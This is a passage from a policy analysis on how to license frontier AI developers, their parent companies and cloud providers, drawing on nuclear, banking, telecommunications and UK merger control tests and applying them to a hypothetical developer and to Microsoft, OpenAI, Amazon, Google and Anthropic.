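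The committee insisted that SB 1047 was not a licensing regime. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, imposes no duties on cluster operators. Tarn Cloud would therefore have no duties under that law for the frontier models that Larch trains on its machines.

### Owners and operators of a nuclear reactor

US nuclear law requires both the owner and the operator of a reactor to be licensed. Under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, nobody may "acquire, possess, or use" a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Because possession alone requires a license, a company that owns part of a reactor needs one even if it does not operate the reactor.

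Southern Nuclear runs the reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but four other organizations own them: Georgia Power (45.7%), Oglethorpe Power (30%), the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia (22.7%) and the city of Dalton's utility (1.6%). The licenses name all five, but only Southern Nuclear may operate the plant.

Southern Nuclear has the safety duties. It must employ qualified reactor operators, stay within technical limits, report unusual events and admit inspectors. The eCFR's *Issuance of operating license* requires the NRC to find, before it licenses a plant to operate, that the builders have substantially finished the plant as its construction permit requires and that it will run as the application describes.

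The owners of a nuclear plant have mainly financial duties. They pay for safe operation and set aside funds for decommissioning, the work of dismantling the plant and cleaning the site after it closes. When states began to open electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that some owners would no longer be able to pay. In a draft policy, the NRC (1996) promised to identify all owners, "indirect as well as direct", which would include parent companies.

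The commission also monitors changes in an owner's finances when the license is not transferred. A regulated electric utility can usually recover its costs through the prices it charges customers, so the NRC asks it for less financial information. A rule from the NRC (2004) requires a licensee that loses that status while keeping its license to notify the commission and show that it can still cover its costs. An AI regulator could require the same notice from a laboratory whose parent stopped funding it.

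Co-owners normally divide the costs by share, so if decommissioning cost $1 billion, Dalton would owe $16 million. The NRC's *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997) left open the possibility of imposing joint and several liability in highly unusual cases where public safety was at stake. Joint and several liability lets a government collect the whole debt from any one debtor. Dalton could then owe far more than its share, unless its stake was small enough for the NRC's exception for trivial holdings.

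Some joint owners petitioned the commission to change this policy. The NRC (2000) received comments from 16 nuclear licensees and groups representing them, and none wanted the commission to keep the option of joint liability. Small minority owners supported the petition and the other utilities generally opposed it, so even after decades of licensing owners, the industry had not agreed on who should pay when one of them failed.

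A data center license could copy the division of duties between operator and owner, but it would protect less, because a reactor stays in its building, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights can run it elsewhere. The rule on possession may be more useful to borrow. A law against possessing a frontier model's weights without authorization would cover Larch Models and cloud companies that hold copies for resale, without having to define "developer" or "affiliate". It would need an exception for published weights, or everyone who had downloaded Meta's Llama could become an unlicensed holder.

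### Forbidding one group to own both

Rep. Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would change the ownership of AI companies as well as their obligations. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) describes a charter that combines the structural separation in bank charters with the testing that governments require for nuclear materials. According to Broadband Breakfast, Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on charters for smaller companies.

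A chartered company would have to choose between AI infrastructure and AI systems, and stay out of search and social media. It could not own businesses in retail, banking, pharmaceuticals and some other industries. The framework would also prohibit cross-equity stakes, deals that tie one company's product exclusively to another's, and executives sitting on the boards of both an infrastructure company and an AI company. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown directly.

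Jayapal's argument for separation is mostly about economic power and privacy. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she wrote that separation would stop large technology companies from building AI into widely used platforms and training it on data about what people do online. She also expects it to make room for other developers. The framework also addresses accidents, but mainly through testing and shutdown powers, which a law could adopt without breaking up any company.

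In a December 1 interview, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, would have to sell either its infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Amazon develops its own Nova models, so it would have to give up either Nova or the cloud business. If it kept the cloud business, the ban on cross-equity stakes would probably also force it to sell its shares in Anthropic.

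The answer is less clear for other groups without a definition of "AI company". If the AI company is Google LLC, Alphabet could move the data centers into a sister company. Google LLC would then own only models, but Alphabet would still control both. If the AI company is Alphabet and everything it controls, Alphabet would have to sell either Gemini or the data centers. If it kept Gemini, it would also have to sell Search and YouTube.

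Jayapal compares her plan to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. The act barred banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in dealing in securities, but it did not say how much dealing that meant, which let the Federal Reserve loosen the ban. In 1987 the Fed decided that an affiliate could earn up to 5% of its revenue from the restricted business, and it raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. By the time Congress repealed the ban in 1999, the Fed had already allowed a good deal of affiliation.

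The framework's prospects improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues report Democratic totals of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump. The party has not settled what AI legislation to pursue.

### How finance regulators treated technology groups

Financial regulators faced a similar choice when technology companies began to offer payments and loans. In 2022, staff at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, compared three ways to regulate these groups. The right-hand column applies each to frontier AI.

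| Approach | In finance | Applied to Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | A large technology group may not run regulated financial businesses | Alphabet may keep its data centers or its frontier models, but not both |
| Segregation | The group puts its financial businesses under one holding company, with limits on its dealings with the rest | Alphabet puts its frontier AI work under one holding company, which buys computing from Google Cloud on terms the regulator can inspect |
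| Inclusion | Regulators set requirements for the whole group, including the parent | The regulator supervises Alphabet |

Restriction is the closest to Jayapal's framework, and inclusion resembles the Fed's supervision of a bank's parent. Segregation is a compromise that lets the group keep both businesses, provided the regulator can police what passes between them, which is largely customer data and money in finance but would be model weights and computing power in frontier AI. Because a laboratory needs its sister company's machines every day, the regulator would have to monitor their use constantly, whereas loans between financial affiliates are occasional.

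China adopted something close to segregation for financial groups. Starting November 1, 2020, a company that controlled at least two kinds of financial institution, above certain sizes, had to get a license from the central bank as a financial holding company. A group with mostly nonfinancial businesses could put its financial companies under a new holding company and keep its other businesses outside it.

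The best-known company affected was Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Ant runs the Alipay payment app and arranged huge numbers of consumer loans, which banks mostly funded. It planned to sell at least $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale on November 3, two days before trading was due to start, after regulators summoned Ant's controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, and its executives.

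In April 2021 Ant agreed to apply to become a financial holding company. This would put Ant itself, not just a new subsidiary, under the central bank's supervision. Alibaba, which owned about a third of Ant, stayed outside. Ant also moved its consumer credit business into a separately licensed company. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. That July the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan, almost $1 billion, and said they had dealt with most of its outstanding problems. The central bank had still not approved the holding company application.

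Alipay kept working throughout, so regulators can impose a new structure on a large technology company without shutting down its service. But Ant valued itself at about $79 billion in a 2023 share buyback, down from roughly $315 billion at the price set for the 2020 sale. The drop is hard to attribute to the holding company rules, because China was also tightening its rules on lending and competition, and Ma had publicly criticized financial regulators days before the suspension. The authorities could also use the pending share sale as leverage. An American agency would have to defend a similar order in court.

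### Data centers with several owners

Both layered licensing and separation assume that a regulator can identify the owner of the infrastructure. At Abilene, the Texas site where OpenAI trains models, several companies could be considered the owner. Crusoe, which builds and runs the site, formed a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure to own buildings there. Oracle leases the buildings and supplies the computers, and OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle.

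A joint venture is a company that two or more others own together, usually for one project. Its investors may contribute only money. If the Abilene venture held the infrastructure license, it would own the building and cooling equipment, but Oracle would control the computers. The license should probably go to Oracle for the computers and to Crusoe for the site, with the venture and its investors named as owners. This would follow the pattern of nuclear licensing, in which the owners' responsibility is mainly financial.

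Meta's Hyperion project shows how a joint venture could weaken a ban on owning both models and infrastructure. Meta kept only a 20% stake in the venture, but it leases and manages the buildings and will decide how they are used. It has also promised to cover part of the investors' loss if the buildings fall below a certain value after it leaves.

If Jayapal's rule treated only majority owners as owners, Meta could satisfy it by selling 80% of every data center and leasing them all back. If the rule counted long leases as ownership, it would cover Anthropic, which has hundreds of billions of dollars in lease commitments and would then need a cloud company to hold the leases on its behalf. A workable rule would have to depend on who controls access to the machines, while allowing a developer enough control to keep its own weights safe.

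### A training run on a partner's cloud

Suppose Larch Research wants to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, which takes 35 days on Tarn Cloud's cluster of 100,000 chips. Tarn owns the chips and employs the technicians. The building belongs to Fell Data, a joint venture owned 60% by a pension fund and 40% by Tarn. Fell Data's site manager runs the power and cooling.

**Copying the weights.** Larch Research's engineers can copy the model because their software saves a version of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few hours in case a machine fails. Tarn's administrators may also be able to copy it. Redmond Channel Partner (2024) reported that Microsoft had pledged to encrypt customers' data "in transit and at rest" and not to use developers' models to train its own. Those promises are useful, but chips normally need the decrypted weights to work on them. Unless the hardware protects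 data in use, an administrator with deep enough access to the machines could take the weights from memory. Fell Data's site manager can't read the weights, but he could let a thief into the building.

Tarn can also make copying slower. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. Copying it out over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes a little over five minutes. If Tarn limited outbound traffic from the training cluster to 100 megabits a second, copying would take nearly four days, which would give someone a chance to notice. A model license for Larch Research could not directly require this limit, because Tarn runs the network.

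Larch Research can stop the training run by shutting down its own software. Tarn can block Larch's account or turn off the servers, and Fell Data can cut the power to the building, which would also stop every other customer's work there. None of these actions deletes the checkpoints. If Larch Research has stored one with another cloud company, it can resume there and lose only a few hours' progress. An order to stop therefore has to forbid Larch Research from continuing the run anywhere and require Tarn to preserve or lock the copies it holds.

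| Company | Under layered licenses | Under separation |
|---|---|---|
| Larch Research | Model license: tests the model, protects the weights, halts the run when ordered | Needs a charter and may not own data centers |
| Larch Models | Needs permission to hold and sell the weights | Needs a charter if the law counts it as an AI company |
| Larch Holdings | No duties, unless the law adds some for parents | May not own an infrastructure company as well |
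| Tarn Cloud | Infrastructure license: checks customers, secures the machines, limits outbound traffic, stops the run when ordered | May not train models or own Larch shares; the effect on its loans is unclear |
| Fell Data | Reports its owners and secures the building | Counts as infrastructure, so Larch probably could not invest in it |
| The pension fund | Named to the regulator | Unclear, if it also owns shares in AI companies |

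Separation would change little about this run. Tarn owns no Larch shares and Larch owns no data centers, so they already comply with the main rule. Larch Holdings could still order its laboratory to start before the outside testers had finished, and Tarn could still threaten to call in its loans. Layered licensing would do more, because the regulator could order Tarn to stop the run if Larch refused. The pension fund would be a problem for separation, since most large funds own shares in both cloud companies and AI developers. Congress would have to set a percentage below which a stake doesn't count.

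Separation would have more effect on integrated groups such as Alphabet, where one chief executive can move chips between the laboratory and the cloud business. It would end the conflict of interest in those decisions, but it would also put Gemini's weights on another company's machines, and that company's staff might be able to copy them. If DeepMind's bid for independence from Alphabet had succeeded, it would have been in a similar position, since it would still have relied on Google for money and probably for machines.

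### Duplicated duties, blurred blame and lost scale

Layered licensing would give several companies overlapping work. Larch Research and Tarn would both have to secure the weights, investigate breaches and report them, and a small developer might struggle with the paperwork. Smith warned that overly complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* raised a similar concern in 2023, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for licenses for powerful models. Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees specializing in governing new technologies, and few start-ups could match that.

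A separate license for data centers could also save work. If five developers rent from the same six cloud companies and each has to check its suppliers' security, they carry out 30 reviews. A regulator could inspect each cloud company once, for a total of six inspections, and all five developers could rely on the results. A start-up could then train in an approved data center without having to prove anything about the building's physical security. The saving disappears if the regulator asks every developer to document the same facilities again.

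Responsibility is harder to divide when something goes wrong. If a thief stole Larch's weights using a Tarn administrator's password after a Larch engineer had turned off an alarm, each company could truthfully blame the other, and a regulator could spend months working out their shares while copies of the model spread. The NRC can at least start from known ownership percentages when it divides decommissioning costs, but Larch and Tarn have no such figures for a security failure.

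SB 1047 would have made liability joint and several. It would also have required courts to look past the separate companies in a group if the owners had purposely and unreasonably arranged them to limit liability, or if the structure would frustrate the collection of penalties. Cloud companies would object that they could end up paying for a customer's mistakes, much as the small reactor owners did.

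A milder rule would make the model's licensee responsible to the regulator for the weights wherever they are stored, and let the licensee recover money from the cloud company under their contract. Tarn would still be responsible for its own license conditions. This works only if Larch Research can bargain with Tarn. As Larch's main lender, Tarn might refuse to accept any liability, so the law would need to set some minimum contract terms.

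The objection about scale applies mainly to separation. Google can plan its chips, data centers and models together and pay for training out of advertising profits. A separate Gemini company would have to raise money for training from investors and rent its machines at a price that included the provider's profit.

Supporters of separation can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI reached the frontier on rented computers, but both had large investments from their cloud suppliers, and the framework would ban such cross-equity stakes. A start-up under Jayapal's rules could still borrow from a cloud company, sign long leases or sell shares to the public. Anthropic can now use all three, but it had no public shareholders and little revenue when it signed its first deals with Amazon and Google in 2023.

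## When an investor or partner is in control

A cloud company that lends a developer money, buys its shares and rents it computers can gain as much power over the developer as a parent company has. Legislators who want to supervise parents, or to stop cloud companies from owning developers, have to decide how much power counts as control. They also have to decide this when they regulate only the company that trains the model, if the law counts affiliates' revenue, as California's SB 53 does.

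At Larch, a test that counted only votes would identify Larch Holdings and leave out Tarn Cloud, which lends to the group but owns no shares. American banking law, American telecommunications law and British merger law define control differently, and so lead to different answers about Microsoft's power over OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's power over Anthropic.

### The banking test

A company controls a bank under the Bank Holding Company Act if it meets any one of three conditions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020):

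- It owns, or has the power to vote, at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares.
- It controls the election of a majority of the bank's directors.
- It exercises a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. The Fed decides this, after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard.

The original act of 1956 contained only the conditions on shares and directors. Congress added the controlling influence condition in 1970 because an investor could hold just under 25%, elect fewer than half of the directors and still direct the bank. The Federal Reserve interprets this condition broadly, so an investor can meet it even if it cannot decide any important matter. The Fed quotes a 1997 appeals court ruling that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank."

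The Fed sets the threshold this low partly because the act is meant both to ensure that whoever controls a bank has the money and skill to do so safely and to keep commercial companies out of banking. An AI licensing law would share the safety purpose. Congress would have less reason to treat an investor with a modest stake as a parent unless it also adopted something like Jayapal's separation.

The definition of a voting share matters in AI because cloud companies often hold shares without ordinary votes. Under the Federal Reserve's definitions, a share is voting if its owner can help choose directors or vote on the company's operations or other significant policies. A share is nonvoting if the investment is essentially passive, the owner cannot help choose directors, and any votes only protect the share itself, such as a vote on dissolving the company.

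### The Fed's presumptions below 25%

For decades, an investor that wanted 12% of a bank had to work out from old cases and scattered policy statements whether the Federal Reserve would consider it in control. A rule that took effect on September 30, 2020 replaced much of that guesswork with presumptions. It follows the design proposed in the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2019). The larger an investor's stake, the fewer other ties it can have with the bank before the Fed presumes control.

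The table lists the main ties that lead the Fed to presume control under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). The limits in each row also apply to investors in the rows below it.

| Investor's share of any voting class | The Fed presumes control if, for example |
|---|---|
| 5% to 9.99% | The investor's representatives fill a quarter of the board or can block major decisions; business between the companies makes up 10% of the target's yearly revenue or expenses; or a contract lets the investor significantly restrict the target's decisions |
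| 10% to 14.99% | Business between them makes up 5% of revenue or expenses, or is not on market terms |
| 15% to 24.99% | Business between them makes up 2% of revenue or expenses, or the investor's representative chairs the board |
| 25% or more | No other tie is necessary, because the act itself treats the investor as controlling |

Whatever an investor's share of the votes, the Fed presumes that the investor controls a company if it owns a third or more of the company's total equity, has a contract that lets it direct the company's core business decisions, or includes the company in its consolidated accounts.

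Total equity includes nonvoting shares. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Final Rule Provides a Clearer Path for Investors*, the Fed has long regarded the overall size of an investment as a sign of influence. Suppose a company has $100 billion in shareholders' equity, with $60 billion in voting ordinary shares and $40 billion in nonvoting preferred shares. An investor with 4% of the ordinary shares ($2.4 billion) and 80% of the preferred shares ($32 billion) has 34.4% of the total equity. The Fed would presume that the investor was in control even though it had only 4% of the votes.

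An investor can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If an investor has less than 10% of every class of voting securities and none of the presumptions applies, the Fed presumes that it is not in control. The Fed can still decide a case on its facts, but it generally does not expect to find control where no presumption applies.

Under the Fed's rules, Tarn would probably not count as controlling Larch. It holds no Larch shares, so the limits on business ties do not apply to it, even though most of Larch's costs are rent and loan payments to Tarn. Ordinary loans do not usually count as equity. The Fed could presume control only if the loan agreement let Tarn direct Larch's core business decisions.

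### The telecommunications test

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approaches control from the license holder's side. American law forbids the holder of a radio license to transfer control of it without the FCC's permission, so the commission needs a way to detect a transfer that the parties have not reported. In its *Intermountain Microwave* decision of 1963, the FCC listed six questions:

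1. Does the license holder have unrestricted use of the facilities and equipment?
2. Who controls daily operations?
3. Who makes and carries out policy decisions, including applications to the FCC?
4. Who hires, supervises and dismisses the staff?
5. Who pays the bills, including operating expenses?
6. Who receives the money and profits?

The FCC uses no percentages and weighs the answers together. Larch Research would do badly. It runs its daily operations and supervises its own staff, but Larch Holdings makes the policy decisions and supplies the money for the bills, Larch Models collects the revenue, and Tarn can switch off the machines. A regulator could reasonably conclude that Larch Research held the license in name only.

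The question about facilities needs care in frontier AI because most developers rent at least some of their computers. The FCC had a similar problem when license holders wanted to lease out their frequencies, and in 2003 it stopped using the six questions for those leases. A license holder may now let another company use its frequencies if it actively oversees that company and remains responsible to the FCC for that company's conduct. An AI regulator could likewise accept rented computers if the developer kept the authority to start, stop and secure its own runs.

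### Three levels in British merger law

British merger law recognizes three levels of control, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, uses to decide whether it can review a deal. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets them out:

- *Controlling interest* is outright legal control, which normally means more than half of the votes.
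- *De facto control* is the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority of the votes.
- *Material influence* is the ability to affect that policy without being able to determine it, for example by vetoing proposals.

"Policy" here means the company's behavior in the market, including its strategy and its ability to meet its commercial goals. In its guidance, the CMA presumes that a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes has material influence, since it can usually block the special resolutions that a British company needs for major changes. The CMA may also examine holdings of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones.

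The CMA also considers supply contracts, and loans that give the lender more rights than it needs to protect its money. In AI cases it has looked at whether commitments to buy computing, distribution agreements and plans for future collaboration make a developer so dependent that the partner can influence its policy. Tarn could therefore have material influence over Larch without owning any shares.

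### What the CMA found about Microsoft and OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he returned to OpenAI within days. The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI the next month. It suspected that Microsoft's part in these events showed the company had gained more power over OpenAI.

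Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019, but it was too late for the CMA to review that. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control. The CMA looked at three sources of power.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but could not appoint a director, and it could generally vote only on the usual investor protections. But internal documents showed that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy. By late 2024 OpenAI had found other investors and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks, which made it less dependent on Microsoft.

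The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, and that this exclusivity made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies that used other clouds. New terms in January 2025 reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft but did not end it.

**Technology and sales.** Microsoft had an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that included AGI. In early 2023 OpenAI told Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the plan did not go ahead. But Microsoft seems to have been content with OpenAI's deal with Apple.

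The authority decided that Microsoft had been influential in Altman's return but had not driven events. OpenAI's board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of his dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave unless he came back.

In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership. The European Commission had similarly said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis.

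The CMA examined who controlled OpenAI's commercial policy, while a licensing authority would want to know who could start a training run, skip a test or bring forward a release. The authority should therefore not treat the CMA's decision as an answer to its own question. The decision is still reassuring about who makes these choices, because the CMA found that OpenAI chooses which models to develop and what research to pursue. Microsoft had the most power over where OpenAI sold its models and whose computers it used. Even so, a company that decides how much computing a laboratory gets can limit the size of the laboratory's next model.

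### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA also examined Anthropic's two main cloud partners in 2024. In September it dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November it found that Google had not acquired material influence.

Both decisions are out of date because Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024 and Google committed far more in April 2026. A merger authority reviews one transaction at a time, but a licensing authority would have to monitor the relationship for as long as the license lasted.

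The most detailed account of the contracts is a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and draws on documents the agency ordered the companies to produce. The staff often concealed which partnership contains a particular term, so a term in the report may not apply to all three.

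*Boards and consultation.* Microsoft held a nonvoting observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. One person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. It also had to keep the versions on the partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly. Several agreements restricted what developers could offer to rival clouds.

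The cloud companies could receive a share of the developers' revenue. The report cites press accounts that this included revenue from the developers' direct sales.

Developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud service. FTC staff called this "circular spending". According to public reports, Anthropic had committed at the time to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company calculated that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

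Under the Fed's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a duty to consult an investor periodically, or to notify it of important events, does not count as a restriction on the company's decisions. A duty to launch every model on the investor's cloud first might well count, because it ties the release date to another company's readiness. For a license that governs releases, this duty matters more than a seat for an observer.

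The discounts in these partnerships would be harder to judge. When an investor holds between 10% and 15% of a company's votes, the Fed presumes control if the two do business on terms that differ from the market's. FTC staff found that some developers got much larger discounts on computing than certain publicly advertised ones, but the staff had no data on what other large customers negotiated in private.

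### The three cloud companies under each test

The table applies the tests to Microsoft's estimated 23% stake in OpenAI and to the stakes in Anthropic that Amazon (14.7%) and Google (13.7%) are projected to own.

| Test | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of a voting class | Not now; yes in October 2025, if its shares vote | No | No |
| Election of a board majority | No; the Foundation appoints the directors | No; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority | No, for the same reason |
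| The Fed's presumptions from 5% to 25% | Control if its shares vote; otherwise none applies | Control if Class N shares count as voting; otherwise none applies | Same as Amazon |
| A third of total equity | No | No, even if it converted all its notes (23.8%) | No |
| Controlling influence, on the facts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Intermountain Microwave* | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
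| UK controlling interest | No | No | No |
| UK de facto control | No, according to the CMA in March 2025 | Unlikely, but no decision | Unlikely; the CMA found less than material influence in 2024 |
| UK material influence | Yes | Undecided | No in November 2024; terms have since changed |

**Microsoft.** Under the Fed's tests, whether Microsoft controls OpenAI would depend on whether its shares in the company carry votes. If they do, its 27% stake in October 2025 gave it control outright. OpenAI's share sale in March 2026 probably took Microsoft below 25%, but the Code of Federal Regulations presumes that an investor still has control if it was above 25% at any time in the past two years and keeps at least 15%. That presumption would last until about March 2028 unless a single unrelated holder had half of every voting class.

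Microsoft's sales to OpenAI would separately exceed the limit on business ties, which is 2% for an investor of Microsoft's size. If OpenAI spread its additional $250 billion of Azure purchases over ten years, it would pay Microsoft $25 billion a year. That would be less than 2% of OpenAI's total expenses only if those expenses were more than $1.25 trillion a year.

If Microsoft's shares do not vote, it would not be presumed to control OpenAI, because it would hold less than a third of the equity and no presumption about business ties would apply. Under the agreement the CMA examined, Microsoft could vote on little more than the usual investor protections, which could make its interest nonvoting by the Fed's definition. But OpenAI has changed its legal form since then, and FTC staff said in January 2025 that they knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership.

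**Amazon and Google** hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which generally become voting Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. The Fed normally accepts such shares as nonvoting only if the holder can't transfer a large block to one new owner. For example, the holder may sell in a wide public offering or in pieces that give no buyer 2% of a voting class. If Anthropic's terms are looser, the Fed could treat Amazon and Google as already owning the Class A shares.

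Both companies would then be between 10% and 15%, where the limit on business ties is 5%. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 imply costs of $34.5 billion, or about $46 billion a year. Its pledge to Amazon averages more than $10 billion a year, roughly 22% of those costs. Even if Anthropic's costs tripled, the payments to Amazon would be about 7% of them. Google's contract, worth up to $114.5 billion through 2033, would probably exceed the limit too. The Fed would presume that both companies controlled Anthropic, since banking law allows more than one company to control the same firm.

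The telecommunications test suggests the opposite for all three, because the developer is still in charge on most of its six questions. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own operations, hire their own staff and pay their own bills, although they rent computers from several suppliers and share some revenue.

### When the landlord matters more than the shareholder

Amazon and Google together would own about 28% of Anthropic's stock but have almost none of the ordinary votes. The Fed's third-of-equity rule exists for cases like this, where an investor has a lot of money at stake but few votes. Even if Amazon converted all its notes, it would still have to buy new stock equal to about a seventh of Anthropic's existing shares to own a third.

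SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, but it charges Anthropic $15 billion a year for Colossus, equivalent to about a third of Anthropic's recent yearly costs, under a contract SpaceX can end at short notice. This relationship does not count toward control under the Fed's presumptions, because the limits on business ties apply only to investors with at least 5% of a voting class. An investor with 6% that sold Anthropic $5 billion of computing a year would presumably be in control, while SpaceX, with three times the sales, would not be.

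That result makes more sense in banking than in AI. A bank can usually replace a supplier of office software or even its main lender, but a developer may need many months to find another 100,000 advanced chips. In the OpenAI case, the CMA treated exclusive supply of computing power as by itself a possible source of control, and it changed its view of the partnership partly because OpenAI had gained access to other suppliers.

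SpaceX doesn't control Anthropic. It can't tell Anthropic's engineers what to train or when to release it. It can only withdraw what it supplies, and Anthropic has other suppliers. If a licensing law treated SpaceX as Anthropic's parent, it would have to give SpaceX a parent's rights and duties, including access to a rival's safety plans and perhaps a duty to pay for Anthropic's accidents.

A separate category would fit better. A law could define a critical supplier as a company that provides, for example, at least a quarter of a developer's computing power. The law could require the supplier to warn the regulator before cutting off the developer, keep copies of the weights secure during a dispute, and refrain from threatening a cutoff to speed up a release. Tarn would be a critical supplier of Larch. It could also be in control of Larch if its loan agreement let it approve training budgets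 or launch dates.

### Fixed lines or case-by-case judgment

With a fixed percentage, companies know before they sign a contract whether an investor would count as in control, and a regulator with a small staff can check a list of shareholders quickly. But investors can hold just less than the percentage. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* (2024) repeats a description of the Bank Holding Company Act's history as a "cat and mouse" game between banks and regulators. Institutions that Congress had exempted grew quickly and became something different, and Congress had to reconsider the exemptions.

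AI investors would find a threshold based on votes even easier to avoid than bank investors do. A bank's shareholder earns its return mostly from the shares, but a cloud company can earn one by selling computing to the developer and reselling its models, so it can give up votes and still get most of what it wants.

Judging each case separately makes this kind of avoidance harder, because a regulator can find evidence that the share register doesn't show. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In a later submission, it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its potential leverage, although the published decision omits the details. The CMA also found internal documents that cast doubt on both companies' early account of some contract terms.

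The CMA took almost 15 months to reach a decision, from December 8, 2023, when it invited comments, to March 5, 2025. The case timetable, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), shows that the formal inquiry lasted one day, because the CMA had done the work before launching it. In the meantime, Microsoft had gained and given up its observer's seat, OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion, and the two companies had rewritten their computing agreement. A frontier developer can release several models in 15 months, and a licensing authority couldn't wait that long to decide who controlled the developer.

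The Fed's 2020 rule combines the two methods. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said it "clearly lays out the key factors and thresholds," according to American Banker's *Fed issues final rule clarifying standards for bank investors*. Investors were less sure that the presumptions would be flexible enough. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on Control* warned that they could make the Fed's approach more rigid, especially if companies found them as hard to rebut as the earlier ones.

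Commenters also disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Some told the Federal Reserve that low thresholds would discourage investment, including banks' investments in technology start-ups. Others feared that looser rules would let companies influence banks without being supervised. Both concerns apply to AI, where developers need enormous amounts of outside money and only a few companies can supply it.

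An AI law could reduce the conflict by setting one threshold for reporting and another for a parent's duties. It could require any critical supplier, and any investor with 5% of a developer's stock, voting or not, to report its stake and contracts. Reporting takes little work, so its threshold can be low and rigid. The regulator would then decide within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, whether the investor or supplier had enough power over training, security or releases to owe a parent's duties. Until the regulator decided, the investor or supplier could not use any right to approve or delay decisions in those areas. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and SpaceX would all report, and the regulator would spend its time on the few contracts that gave an investor or supplier power over safety.

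To decide whether an investor or partner is in control, the regulator would need presumptions that suit AI better than the Fed's. It should presume control, at any level of ownership, if the investor or partner has the right to set or veto a release date, choose the officer responsible for safety, or approve the size of a training run. It should not presume control from a revenue share alone, which gives the investor a reason to want more sales but no power over the laboratory.

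### Documents that would settle the unclear cases

Most of the uncertain entries in the table depend on facts that the companies already know. Under the Fed's procedure, a company that disputes a finding of control may submit a description of all its current and proposed relationships with the other company and copies of their agreements, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). A licensing law could require the same material with every application, and again whenever the parties change a contract. The regulator would need five things in particular:

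- *OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and current shareholder list.* These would show whether Microsoft's shares vote, on what, and how much of each class it owns. They would settle the Fed's share test and its presumptions for Microsoft. OpenAI may have to publish them if it goes ahead with a stock market listing.
- *The transfer terms of Anthropic's Class N shares.* The company's charter should contain these. They would show whether a banking regulator would count Amazon's and Google's stakes as voting.
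- *Complete partnership agreements.* The CMA and the FTC have both seen many of the important terms, but their published documents leave them out. The regulator would look for vetoes, parity clauses, rights to early access and any power over release dates.
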